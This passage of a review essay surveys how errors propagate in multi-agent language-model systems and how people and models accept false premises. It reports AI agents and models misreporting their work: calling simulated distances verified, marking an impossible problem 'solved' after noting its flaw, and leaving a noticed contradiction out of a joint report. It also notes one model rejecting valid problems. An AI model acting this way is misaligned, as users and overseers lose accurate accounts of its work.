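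Wang and colleagues explain that agents usually accept an invented fact and report it within a few turns, but carry a misread observation further before it surfaces. The difference could also come from the systems. About 23 of the 25 inventions occurred in CaptainAgent, whose runs were typically about ten steps long, and only 2 in Magentic-One, whose runs were about three times as long. The median distance for all errors in CaptainAgent was also 5 steps. Ten misread observations are too few to separate the effect of the kind of error from the effect of run length.

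The 88 runs already had human labels for the decisive mistake, but no human checked a sample of Claude's records. Claude placed the origin within one step of the labeled mistake in 52 runs. Across all 88 runs, it chose an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11. An earlier origin can be compatible with the human label, because a wrong assumption may enter a plan several steps before an agent acts on it.

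Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, found a similar delay in 1,184 failed runs of coding agents. A model drafted the labels, but two people reviewed every run and made the final decisions. The median step was 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for the point after which the agent never recovered, and about 16 for the first visible sign of the error, so an agent could be past recovery before anything looked wrong.

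### Contradicting evidence left unused

The information needed to find an error isn't always lost. In 68 of their 95 failed runs (72%), Wang and colleagues found evidence against the error in the record before the symptom appeared. In 32 of these, it was already there when the error began. The agents dealt with it as follows:

- **Never mentioned:** 41 runs. The evidence was in an agent's input, but no agent referred to it.
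- **Acknowledged but not acted on:** 19 runs. In one, an agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.
- **Acted on:** 7 runs.

In the one remaining run, apparently no agent saw the evidence. When agents responded to signs of trouble, they never fully removed the error. They usually tried again or changed the plan but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

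This resembles the single handoffs in which DeepSeek-V3.2 cited the right evidence and then followed another model's wrong answer. So giving workers access to the sources is not enough if they don't compare those sources with what they have already accepted.

However, the sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out any run in which an agent noticed the evidence, fixed the error and completed the task. We therefore can't infer from the 7 cases out of 68 how often agents use contradicting evidence in general. Contradictions are also easier to spot for someone who reads the whole record and knows that the run failed.

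### Predicting how far an error spreads

Tracing every error through a whole system takes a lot of work, so it would help to predict an error's effect from measurements of each worker. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, propose a model, REPA, for making this prediction. They run a system twice on the same question, once normally and once with a planted error. Another language model, the observer, then scores how much each worker's input and output changed between the two runs, from 0 (no change) to 1.

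REPA uses many such pairs to estimate two relationships for each worker:

- input difference = *A* × differences in the material and messages it receives
- output difference = *M* × input difference

The differences are lists of four scores, for factual errors, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance. *A* and *M* are therefore matrices, but the idea is the same with single numbers. For three workers in a row, with *z* as the initial difference, the predicted difference in the final output is:

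*M*₃*A*₃ × *M*₂*A*₂ × *M*₁*A*₁ × *z*

If each worker halves the difference it receives, an initial difference of 0.8 becomes 0.1 after three workers. When a worker receives messages along several paths, REPA adds their contributions. REPA predicts the size of a change rather than the chance that a check misses an error, so unlike Singh and Pawar's formula, it doesn't assume that checks miss errors independently. It does assume that each worker responds roughly in proportion to the difference it receives.

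Yu and colleagues tested REPA on multi-hop questions with three Qwen models and six ways of connecting the workers. REPA was good at ranking the test conditions by how strongly errors spread, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 between prediction and measurement (1 means the same order). The best simpler method, which predicted the final difference directly from the initial one, reached 0.36 to 0.58.

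REPA was much less useful for predicting the size of the effect. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler method. Across ten sets of questions, its average error ranged from 0.02, for questions about DNA, to 0.49. REPA can help identify which arrangement is more vulnerable, but it doesn't give the probability of a wrong final answer.

Yu and colleagues measured the workers while they were running together, and fitted separate values for each position in each system. The results don't show that someone could predict how a new combination would behave by testing its workers one at a time. The researchers also gave the observer information about the planted errors, with an instruction not to treat it as evidence, so its scores may have been influenced by what the researchers expected.

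A factual error lowered average accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points when it was in one worker's input, and by 16 to 27 points when it was in the input that all the workers shared. When only one worker has the wrong information, the others may still have what they need to answer correctly.

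## When a downstream worker reports a problem

In 19 of the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent mentioned evidence against an error and then carried on as before. A worker must notice the error, decline to use the wrong statement, and tell someone who can deal with it. Many experiments combine these three steps into one score, although a worker can take one without the others.

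In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, Yang and Wang (2026) measured the steps separately. They gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was valid, and the other was physically impossible because of a single changed value or assumption. Every reply had to include a status, "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt didn't warn that a problem might be faulty.

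In one pair, a beam lies on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. The loads on the beam must lift its left end by 3.49 mm. The impossible version states that a gauge measured the left end moving 2.84 mm *down*. Four models replied as follows:

| Model | Noticed the conflict | Used the gauge reading | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Yes | No | Cannot solve |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Yes | No | Solved |
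| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | No, it took the reading as proof that the end stayed down | Yes | Solved |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | No | Yes | Solved |

Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, set it aside and solved the corrected problem. An engineer who read the whole reply would learn about the fault, but a program that read only the status would not.

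The newest Claude models usually failed this way. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. They stated the flaw in all 12 replies, but in 11 they solved a corrected problem and still reported "solved". Six of those 11 disclosed the correction in the structured part of the answer, and the other five only in the surrounding prose. Eight of the 11 concerned the beam and its gauge, where ignoring one reading is a natural fix, so the pattern may be less common on other problems.

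The older Claude Opus 4.8 more often identified a flaw in a premise but used the premise anyway. It stated the flaw in 8 of its 23 failures, and in 5 of those it still calculated results for the impossible situation.

A model can also reject a problem without finding a flaw in it. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 impossible problems and 14 valid ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand. The other 13 models named the planted flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections.

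Other scoring methods hide these differences. Jia and Mu told their judge to classify a remark such as "this seems high, but proceeding" by the final answer that followed, so a model that noticed an error and used the wrong value anyway counted the same as one that never noticed. In Kraishan's study, an agent that noticed a fault and kept quiet counted as having missed it. Agents do sometimes keep quiet about faults they notice. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) compares agents' joint reports on a document with private notes collected while they worked. In one run, the notes mention a contradiction that the final report leaves out.

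### Something to check against

In 2020, Ought tested how well people could judge an argument when each person saw only one step and so had little to check that step against.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotes from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotes that undermined the argument. Each judge saw either the main claim with its subclaims or one subclaim with its quotes, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

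Judges who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance, so they had no useful outside knowledge. With the argument, their success depended heavily on how Ought combined their estimates. These are the results for 25 false claims and 24 true ones:

| A step passes if | False claims rejected (hit rate) | True claims rejected (false alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate a quarter of the way up from the lowest is above 50% | 16 (64%) | 12 (50%) |
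| Roughly the lowest estimate is above 23% | 24 (96%) | 14 (58%) |

Ought chose the second rule after seeing the data, so the rule looks better than it would on new claims. Under the first rule, the judges were only slightly more likely to reject a false claim than a true one. But some of their rejections of true claims were reasonable. In 8 of the 12 cases, mistakes by the experts who built the argument contributed substantially to the rejection, so the argument may have been weak even though its conclusion was right.

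The judges were best at catching steps that looked implausible on their own. Nine of the false claims had at least one step with a combined estimate below 25%, compared with one of the true claims.

The judges often missed a lack of evidence, which contributed to eight of the nine false claims that passed under the first rule. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. There was no subclaim that the politics was the reason for the excitement, and the reviewer in fact cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges could have spotted this gap from the text they had, but nothing in that text contradicted the claim.

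Judges who saw only the supporting quotes could not have caught another error, the claim that a film was about high-school activists. The quotes called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", but elsewhere the review made clear that they were older and that one was a college graduate.

The second expert did know it, but couldn't easily tell them, because rebuttals had to be short quotes from the review and no short quote made the point. In the China example, the problem was something the review didn't say, so the expert had nothing to quote.

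Ought's judges also tended to believe what they read. For most steps, their average estimate that the claim was true was above 50%, even when it was false. The experiment was small and exploratory, and the experts were Ought employees who knew its purpose. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, so the exact rates are less informative than the reasons for the mistakes.

### How plausible the wrong value is

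Even when nothing in the input contradicts a wrong value, a model may have information from training that shows it is wrong. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested whether models use that information. Earlier findings were mixed. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues found that models relied much more on what they learned in training than on a changed document. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie and colleagues) found that models could rely heavily on either one, depending on how the document was framed.

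Wu and colleagues asked six models 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and dates. The models answered first from memory and then with a document containing the answer, which the researchers had often changed. They multiplied some numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and replaced names with others that ranged from similar to absurd.

| Model | Followed a wrong document despite knowing the answer | Followed a correct document after a wrong answer from memory |
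|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Claude 3 Opus followed wrong documents about half as often as GPT-4o but followed correct ones just as often. So it was better at telling correct documents from wrong ones, not just more reluctant to believe documents.

Models were less likely to adopt a value the further it was from the truth, and less likely to do so when they were confident in their own answer. For example, one question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, to treat agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It kept that answer when the document gave 300 mg, but switched to 45 mg when the document gave that dose, which is 50% above the reference maximum.

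This example also shows that rejecting a wrong value doesn't always lead to the right one. Because ClashEval scores only the answer, it doesn't show whether a model that ignored the 300 mg figure warned the user about the document.

The models in *ClashEval* are now old, but plausible errors also often got past the shopping agents that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2026.

### Who or what supplied the value

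A worker that can't check a value may judge it by its source. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) asked eight models trivia questions and added a note that a "verified source" supported a particular wrong answer. In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers the model had got right without it.

In all five open models, a note worded as a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers, and one from a "verified source" changed the most. Most of the eight models also accepted the wrong answer less often when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert. However, that user was only "pretty sure" of the answer, so the weaker wording may explain some of the difference.

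Kumar and Chopra's experiments on the models' internal activity are better evidence that models treat sources and users differently. They measured how this activity changed when a source supported the wrong answer and when a user did, then removed each change separately while the model answered. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source's effect reduced agreement with wrong sources by 70 percentage points and with wrong users by 17. Removing the user's effect reduced agreement with wrong users by 42 points and with wrong sources by 11. Two other models showed the same pattern, but a fourth did not clearly show it. Training a model to disagree with mistaken users may therefore do little to protect it from a wrong search result marked as verified.

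These effects are large, but Gong and colleagues found no detectable difference between labeling a draft as a teammate's and labeling it as an unverified tool's. Neither label implies that anyone has checked the draft. Their receivers also had passages containing the answer, while the trivia questions came with no evidence.

#### Learning whom to trust

A worker's record is better evidence of its reliability than a label is. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use such a record. A model saw five earlier questions and two peer models' answers to them. One peer had always been right and the other always wrong. The model then read both peers' reasoning on a new question and answered it.

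The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on this task with a reward for correct answers. On mathematics problems it scored:

- 64.9% when trained and tested without peers
- 86.5% when the reliable peer was right again
- 81.1% when the peers swapped roles, so that the reliable one was wrong
- 48.7% when both peers were wrong

If the model had trusted the peer with the better record, swapping the roles should have lowered its score sharply. The small drop suggests that it mostly judged the new answers and ignored the record. But it didn't judge them independently, since it did worse with two wrong peers than with none.

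Zhou and colleagues then split the task in two. The model first saw only the record and wrote an assessment of each peer. It then received this assessment with the new question and answers, but without the record. With an added reward for identifying the reliable peer, its score rose from 86.5% to 100%. (The percentages suggest that there were only 37 test questions.)

Larger models benefited without extra training. In one test with 90 questions, three of four peers gave deliberately misleading answers, and the two-stage method raised the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash from 87.8% to 98.9%. The fourth peer was always right, so a model could answer every question correctly by identifying that peer. Real workers with good records still make mistakes. When the researchers made the trusted peer give wrong answers, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points. Learning whom to trust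 can protect a worker from unreliable colleagues, but it makes a reliable colleague's occasional mistakes harder to catch.

#### Tools that fail without an error message

Tools can signal that they have failed, but people and models seldom signal their own mistakes. *Tools Fail* studied tools that fail silently, including a deliberately faulty calculator. According to Kraishan's summary, models often accepted the calculator's wrong results but caught more of them after a short warning.

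Kraishan's agents noticed open failures much more often than silent ones. They reacted to each type of open failure about equally often (91.6% of timeouts, 91.2% of missing tools and 91.2% of renamed parameters), although these require different responses. Timeouts and corrupted values occurred at about the same point in a task, so timing doesn't explain why the agents missed more corrupted values. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message rather than to the content of a result.

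Kraishan compared three reasoning models, used as agents, with ordinary versions from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered the task about equally often. Three pairs are too few for a general conclusion about reasoning models, and the difference in noticing was clear mainly for Qwen.

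Within each type of fault, agents that noticed the fault recovered more often, but part of that advantage came from differences between the models. Across all types, agents recovered in 55.6% of trials in which they noticed a fault and 55.7% of those in which they didn't. Corrupted values, which are included in these overall rates, were both the hardest faults to notice and among the easiest to recover from.

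Kraishan's measure of recovery also misses some harm because it compares only the final state of the files, bookings and accounts that an agent worked on. If the agent reads a wrong balance and reports it to the user as fact, that state is still correct and the trial can count as a recovery, even though the error stays silent in *Tools Fail*'s terms. Similarly, *Outcome Monitors* found that corrupted values spread to later steps in about one in five of the runs where researchers could trace them, and about two thirds of those runs still passed the test.

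### Being asked to judge

Whether models correct or adopt other workers' errors depends largely on what they are asked to do. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) showed this in *Solving versus Verifying* by giving the same models the same inputs with two different requests. The difference in requests largely explains why the results described so far seem inconsistent. Tsui found that models readily correct an error in a user's message, and models object to false premises far more often when asked to check them, but they also adopt wrong drafts when asked to build on them.

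They took 91 short tax cases and added statements that contradicted the facts. In one case, Alice and Bob file their taxes separately, and the added sentence says that they file jointly. This produced 108 contradictory cases. When asked to solve a case, a model had to return the tax due, or no value if the facts didn't determine it. When asked to verify a case, it had to say whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, and choose "none", "missing" or "contradiction" as the fault. The four models that were accurate on normal cases gave these results:

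| Model | Withheld the answer to a contradictory case when solving | Flagged the contradiction when verifying | Flagged a contradiction in a normal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.0% | 83.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.2% | 77.2% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 14.8% | 75.3% | 0.7% |

When GPT-5 mini solved the contradictory version of Alice and Bob's case, it returned $6,621, the correct answer to the original version. When it verified the same text, it flagged that the couple couldn't file both jointly and separately.

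Verifying the text requires comparing its facts, but solving the problem doesn't, because the calculation needs only one filing status and the text supplies two. Sadowski and Chudziak similarly suggest that a missing fact leaves a step of the calculation without an input, while a contradiction leaves the model with something to use at every step. Consistent with this, the six models they tested withheld their answers in 27% to 92% of cases from which the researchers had removed a necessary number.

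This may also explain why Ought's judges, unlike these models, often failed to notice that something was missing. A person can estimate how likely a claim is even when a reason is missing, whereas a tax calculation can't be completed without the income.

The tax experiment doesn't show whether the models detected the contradictions while solving. They could return only a number or no value, and the researchers didn't see their reasoning. A model might have detected the conflict and chosen one filing status, but had no way to report it.

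Asking the models to report any kind of fault would have produced too many objections. They labelled 80% of the *normal* cases "missing", often with some justification, since the cases left out details such as the taxpayer's age. Only the "contradiction" label was reliable, and it worked best for clear conflicts. The four models caught 95% to 97% of contradictions about filing status, but only 30% to 59% of those about dependants. Saying that a taxpayer has a child doesn't strictly contradict saying that they have no dependants, because a child must meet certain conditions to count as a dependant.

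A reminder to check is less reliable than a separate request to judge. Kraishan told two models to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. They detected 60.6% of corrupted values without the reminder and 59.6% with it. But a reminder worked well for Yang and Wang, who told models to look for missing, contradictory or impossible data and not to solve a faulty problem. Five Claude models then rejected 43 of 45 impossible problems.

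Yang and Wang's instruction was more specific, and each of their models had a single problem to solve. Kraishan's agents had to notice a fault while carrying out a longer plan, which he thinks may have weakened the reminder. The two studies also used different models, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

### A place in the answer to object

Yang and Wang also tested whether the answer format affects how often models object. They replaced the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, without telling the models to check for flaws. They ran both formats on four Claude models:

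| Model | Impossible problems rejected: "cannot solve" → "flawed" | Valid problems solved: "cannot solve" → "flawed" |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 → 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 → 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 → 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 → 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 → 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 → 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 → 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 → 7 of 16 |

The new format raised rejections of impossible problems to nearly 100%, but three of the models solved fewer valid problems. Wrong rejections explain only part of this drop. Opus 4.8 solved five fewer valid problems but wrongly rejected only two, and Sonnet 5.5 solved four fewer but rejected none. The number of pairs in which a model both solved the valid problem and rejected the impossible one rose for every model except Sonnet 5.5, which fell from 26 pairs to 25.

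The size of the benefit for Opus 5 is uncertain. In three earlier runs with the "cannot solve" format, the model rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the same 30 problems. Yang and Wang had not changed the prompt, and they couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or its answers vary that much. The new format gained only one rejection over the best of those runs, instead of 18.

Giving models a way to decline isn't enough. The models in the tax experiment could always return no value, and the instructions told them when to do so, but they rarely did so for contradictions. The option "cannot solve" has a similar weakness, because a model that can repair a faulty problem may not consider it unsolvable. "Flawed" describes the problem accurately even if the model has an answer.

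Neither study isolates the effect of the label. Yang and Wang changed the label and asked for an explanation at the same time. Sadowski and Chudziak introduced the label "contradiction" along with their request to verify, so some of the improvement they attribute to the request may come from the label.

Giving models a place to object may also help them notice flaws, as well as report those they have already noticed. In Yang and Wang's first round of tests, Opus 4.8 did not mention the flaw in 15 of its 23 failures. With "flawed" as an option, it rejected all 30 impossible problems. The word probably prompted the model to look for flaws.

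## How people accept false statements they were not asked to check

When Yang and Wang added "flawed" as an answer option, models began rejecting impossible problems they had been answering. People seldom get such a prompt, and they read most statements for some purpose other than checking them. To study what people miss, psychologists have asked them about things they know, with a wrong word in the question.

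### The Moses illusion

The best-known example is the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Erickson and Mattson introduced it in 1981, and psychologists call the effect the Moses illusion. They used four questions of this type and told participants that some questions might be distorted. As Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, report, people gave the expected answer, such as "two", 52.3% of the time even though they knew the relevant facts. (This is an average over the four questions, not the figure for the ark alone.)

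In Erickson and Mattson's experiments, participants accepted 26.5% of false statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark". People missed the error more often when the wrong name was closer in meaning to Noah, the correct name. They no longer missed it when the name was "Nixon".

People who answer "two" might notice the wrong name but ignore it, a silent bypass, because "two" is correct for the story the questioner probably has in mind. In 1991, Reder and Kusbit tested this by asking people either to overlook wrong names or to object to them. If people normally notice the name and ignore it, objecting should be easier. Instead, people were slower and made more mistakes when they had to object.

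Speckmann and Unkelbach made it easy for participants to object. They asked 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted, and always included an option for questions that had no answer. They explained this option in the instructions. In one experiment, some participants also gained 30 euro cents for each correct answer and lost 30 for each wrong one.

| Participants | Distorted questions answered as if sound | Distorted questions flagged (hit rate) | Sound questions flagged (false alarm rate) |
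|---|---|---|---|
| Students, option "can't say" | 49% | 39% | 11% |
| Online workers, option "this question can't be answered in this form" | 53% | 32% | 2% |
| Students, "can't say", no money at stake | 48% | 40% | 11% |
| Students, "can't say", 30 cents per question | 40% | 45% | 11% |

Money reduced the illusion by about a sixth, and lack of knowledge explains little of the rest. The online workers also answered a direct question about each fact, such as who took the animals on the ark. Excluding the facts they didn't know lowered the illusion rate only from 54% to 52%.

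The format resembles that of MultiHoax, and people's hit rates fall within the range of the language models' scores on MultiHoax. But MultiHoax's false premises are much harder to find, so a fair comparison would require people and models to answer the same questions.

### Partial matching

Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, explain the effect by how people search their memory. A question rarely uses the same words as the memory that answers it, so a search that required an exact match would usually fail. People instead accept a memory that overlaps enough with the question. They accept "Moses" because he and Noah are both old, bearded men in biblical stories about water, but they notice "Nixon" because he has nothing to do with the story.

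Earlier experiments had ruled out two other explanations. One was that people skip the wrong word, but they spent at least as long reading it when they missed the error as when they caught it. The other was that people can't retrieve the right fact in time, but studying the facts just beforehand didn't help them catch more errors, even though it made their answers faster and more accurate.

If overlap causes the illusion, drawing attention to how the two names differ should weaken it. Just before asking about the ark, Kamas and colleagues asked some participants which sea Moses parted. Participants caught 59% of distorted questions after a hint of this kind and 47% after an unrelated question. They didn't reject more undistorted questions after the hint.

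In ClashEval, too, the models were more likely to accept a wrong value from a document if it was close to the right one. This is only partly like the question about Moses, which gives no evidence that he built the ark. A document is evidence, and a model that isn't sure of a drug dose may have good reason to follow it.

### Warnings, attention and expertise

Participants in all these experiments knew that some questions would be faulty, so a warning doesn't remove the illusion. Kamas and colleagues tried stronger interventions and measured sensitivity separately from bias. Their sensitivity score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

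| Measure | Distorted questions caught | Sound questions rejected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only looking for errors, without having to answer | 40% → 62% | 5% → 11% | 0.792 → 0.827 |
| Printing the critical word in capitals | 48% → 62% | 4% → 9% | 0.791 → 0.831 |
| First asking what distinguishes the wrong name | 47% → 59% | 4% → 3% | 0.792 → 0.836 |

Looking only for errors may well have made people slightly better at telling faulty questions from sound ones. Kamas and colleagues conclude that it only made people readier to object, because the change in sensitivity wasn't statistically significant. That conclusion is too strong, because the change was 0.035, close to the significant changes of 0.040 and 0.044 for the other two measures. The first experiment, which tested this measure, compared two separate groups of 26 people, while the others compared each person with themselves,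 which makes small differences easier to detect.

The gains are still small compared with those some language models made in PCBench when told to check the premises. Most people apparently can't change how they read that much, though the models' gains may have come with more false alarms, which PCBench didn't count.

A hard-to-read font has a similar trade-off. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, people reading such a font noticed more distorted questions but answered fewer undistorted ones correctly. People seem to trust the first answer that comes to mind less when reading is hard, whether or not that answer is right.

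In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) found that graduate students in biology and history missed fewer errors in questions about their own field than in questions about the other. They still missed some in their own field, even when the wrong word was in bold and underlined. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, although they were searching for gold. An article in The Conversation gives the example of biology students who tried to answer the question "Water contains two atoms of helium and how many atoms of oxygen?"

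The abstract of *Memory and the Moses illusion* reports that people caught errors more often when errors were more common. This suggests a problem for divided work, because a worker whose colleagues are nearly always right gets little practice in catching their mistakes.

### Doubts that people don't report

People who miss the error may still sense that something is off. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, had 100 people answer each question twice, first within five seconds while remembering a visual pattern, then with no time limit or pattern to remember. They responded correctly to 20.4% of distorted questions the first time and 35.9% the second. In about half the cases where their final answer was right, their first answer had been right too, so catching the error doesn't always take long reflection.

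Participants rated their confidence in their first answers at 90.3% on average when they answered a sound question correctly, and at 72.1% when they fell for a distorted one. Some of those who fell for a distorted question may not have known the facts, but probably too few to explain the whole gap, since people answered 89.1% of the sound questions correctly even under time pressure.

In a divided task, this doubt would be useful information, but a colleague who receives only the answer "two" never learns of it.

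People who miss an error can also repeat it later as fact. Kamas and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants first answered questions like the one about the ark and later had to say who took the animals on board. They gave the wrong name 13.8% of the time when the earlier question had contained it, compared with 2.7% when that question had contained the right name and 3.3% when it had contained neither name. For the questions that fooled people most, the rate after a question with the wrong name was 21.5%.

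So answering "two" does no harm in itself, but the person may repeat the wrong name the next time someone asks. According to The Conversation, people also pick up false facts from stories, just as often when they already knew the right fact as when they didn't.

### Does understanding a statement mean believing it?

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert made the more radical claim that people believe every statement at the moment they understand it, and that rejecting it is a second step that takes effort. He took this view from the philosopher Spinoza. Descartes had held the more intuitive view that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to believe it.

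The two views differ on what should happen when someone is interrupted between the steps. If Descartes was right, the person has no belief yet and should mistake true statements for false ones as well as false statements for true ones. If Spinoza was right, the person already believes the statement and should only mistake false statements for true ones.

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, tested whether interrupting people makes them more likely to accept false statements. In a supposed language lesson, participants read sentences such as "A monishna is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials, a tone sounded just afterwards and they had to press a button. Later they had to say which sentences were true. The interruption lowered correct answers on false sentences from 55% to 35%, but made almost no difference on true ones (55%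 without it, 58% with it).

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone tested the idea with a mock sentencing task in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993). Participants read crime reports that included statements clearly marked as false, then recommended a prison sentence. Some participants read false statements that made the crime sound worse, and others read false statements that excused it. Half the participants also had to watch a stream of numbers for the digit 5.

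| Participants | False statements made the crime worse | False statements excused the crime |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 7.03 years | 6.03 years |
| Also watching for the digit 5 | 11.15 years | 5.83 years |

The participants had been told which statements to disregard, but those statements still influenced the busy ones. Flagging an error with a note such as "node A's figure of 18 looks wrong" may therefore do little for a reader who is occupied with something else.

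The results don't prove that belief comes first, however. The interruption may make a person forget the label but still remember the sentence. Since most of what people read is true, "true" is then a sensible guess, even if the person never believed the sentence.

Experiments published in 2005 support a narrower claim. They compared statements whose denial is informative with statements whose denial conveys little. Learning that someone doesn't own a television is informative, but hardly anyone walks barefoot to work, so learning that someone doesn't gives people little to remember. Interruption made people forget that a statement was false only when its denial was uninformative. In a second experiment, people were faster to recognise words implied by a statement when they had been told it was true than when they had been told it was false or told nothing. This is hard to explain if everyone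 starts out believing the statement.

Knowledge also protects people from accepting false statements. In the original interruption experiment, participants could not have known anything about a monishna. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009), in *You Don't Have to Believe Everything You Read*, repeated the experiment with statements on which participants had strong beliefs, such as "Soft soap is edible", and found that interruption no longer made people accept the false ones.

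This seems to conflict with the Moses illusion, in which people miss errors about things they know. The difference may be how obvious the errors are. Calling soap edible, like putting Nixon on the ark, plainly clashes with what readers know about the subject. Distraction is probably most dangerous when a wrong statement is close to the truth or about something unfamiliar, as many wrong subanswers are.

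### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation even though other available information contradicts it. Errors of omission also involve a wrong intermediate answer, because the person takes the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong.

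*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both in a simulated flight task. Eighty students had to keep track of gauges while doing other tasks. Half of them had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. These students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

Students with the aid responded correctly to about 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without it responded correctly to 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges showed that it was wrong. The students had only brief training, so these rates may not hold for pilots.

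Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct rating after a correct suggestion | Correct rating after a wrong suggestion |
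|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong, though even the most experienced group then gave the correct rating less than half the time. It made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. The figures compare ratings made after wrong suggestions with ratings made after correct ones, not with unaided ratings, so they include both the harm done by wrong suggestions and the help given by correct ones.

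The radiologists were rating each mammogram themselves, so they had a reason to look closely, but nobody had asked them to judge the system.

### Wrong output from language models

People seem most willing to consult a language model about facts. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) asked 55 Colombian students whom they would turn to for guidance in 30 situations. The students preferred AI systems for factual questions and people for social and moral ones. They only chose an adviser and never received advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong answer.

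Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested that with 44 doctors in Pakistan, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, and each diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. As in the mammography experiment, nobody worked without advice, so the gap doesn't show how the doctors would have done alone.

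Shaw and Nave (2026) included that baseline in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Their participants solved short reasoning puzzles, either alone or with a chat assistant they could consult. The researchers secretly controlled whether the assistant's answer was right. Participants consulted it on more than half the puzzles. Compared with working alone, their accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by about 15 when it was wrong. Those who had used it were also more confident, even after it had misled them. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback improved performance but didn't remove the effect, much as money had only weakened the Moses illusion.

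This is the closest human counterpart to the experiments in which Gong and colleagues gave models another model's draft. In both, the solver had everything needed to find the answer, the researchers knew how well it did without help, and wrong answers from another source lowered accuracy.

The effect sizes in the two studies aren't comparable. Shaw and Nave's participants could choose whether to open the assistant, and on many puzzles they didn't, whereas Gong and colleagues showed the receiver the draft every time. The puzzles were also of a kind designed to have a tempting wrong answer, so some people who gave the assistant's wrong answer might have reached it by themselves. That is less likely with a question about who directed a film.

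People and models also differ in what they retain after a mistake. A person who finds out that an assistant was wrong can be more careful with it the next day. A model usually starts the next task with no memory of the last one, unless someone gives it a record. This also means that it does not keep the wrong answer, while a person may go on believing one, such as that Moses built the ark.

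## How many planted errors people find when they look

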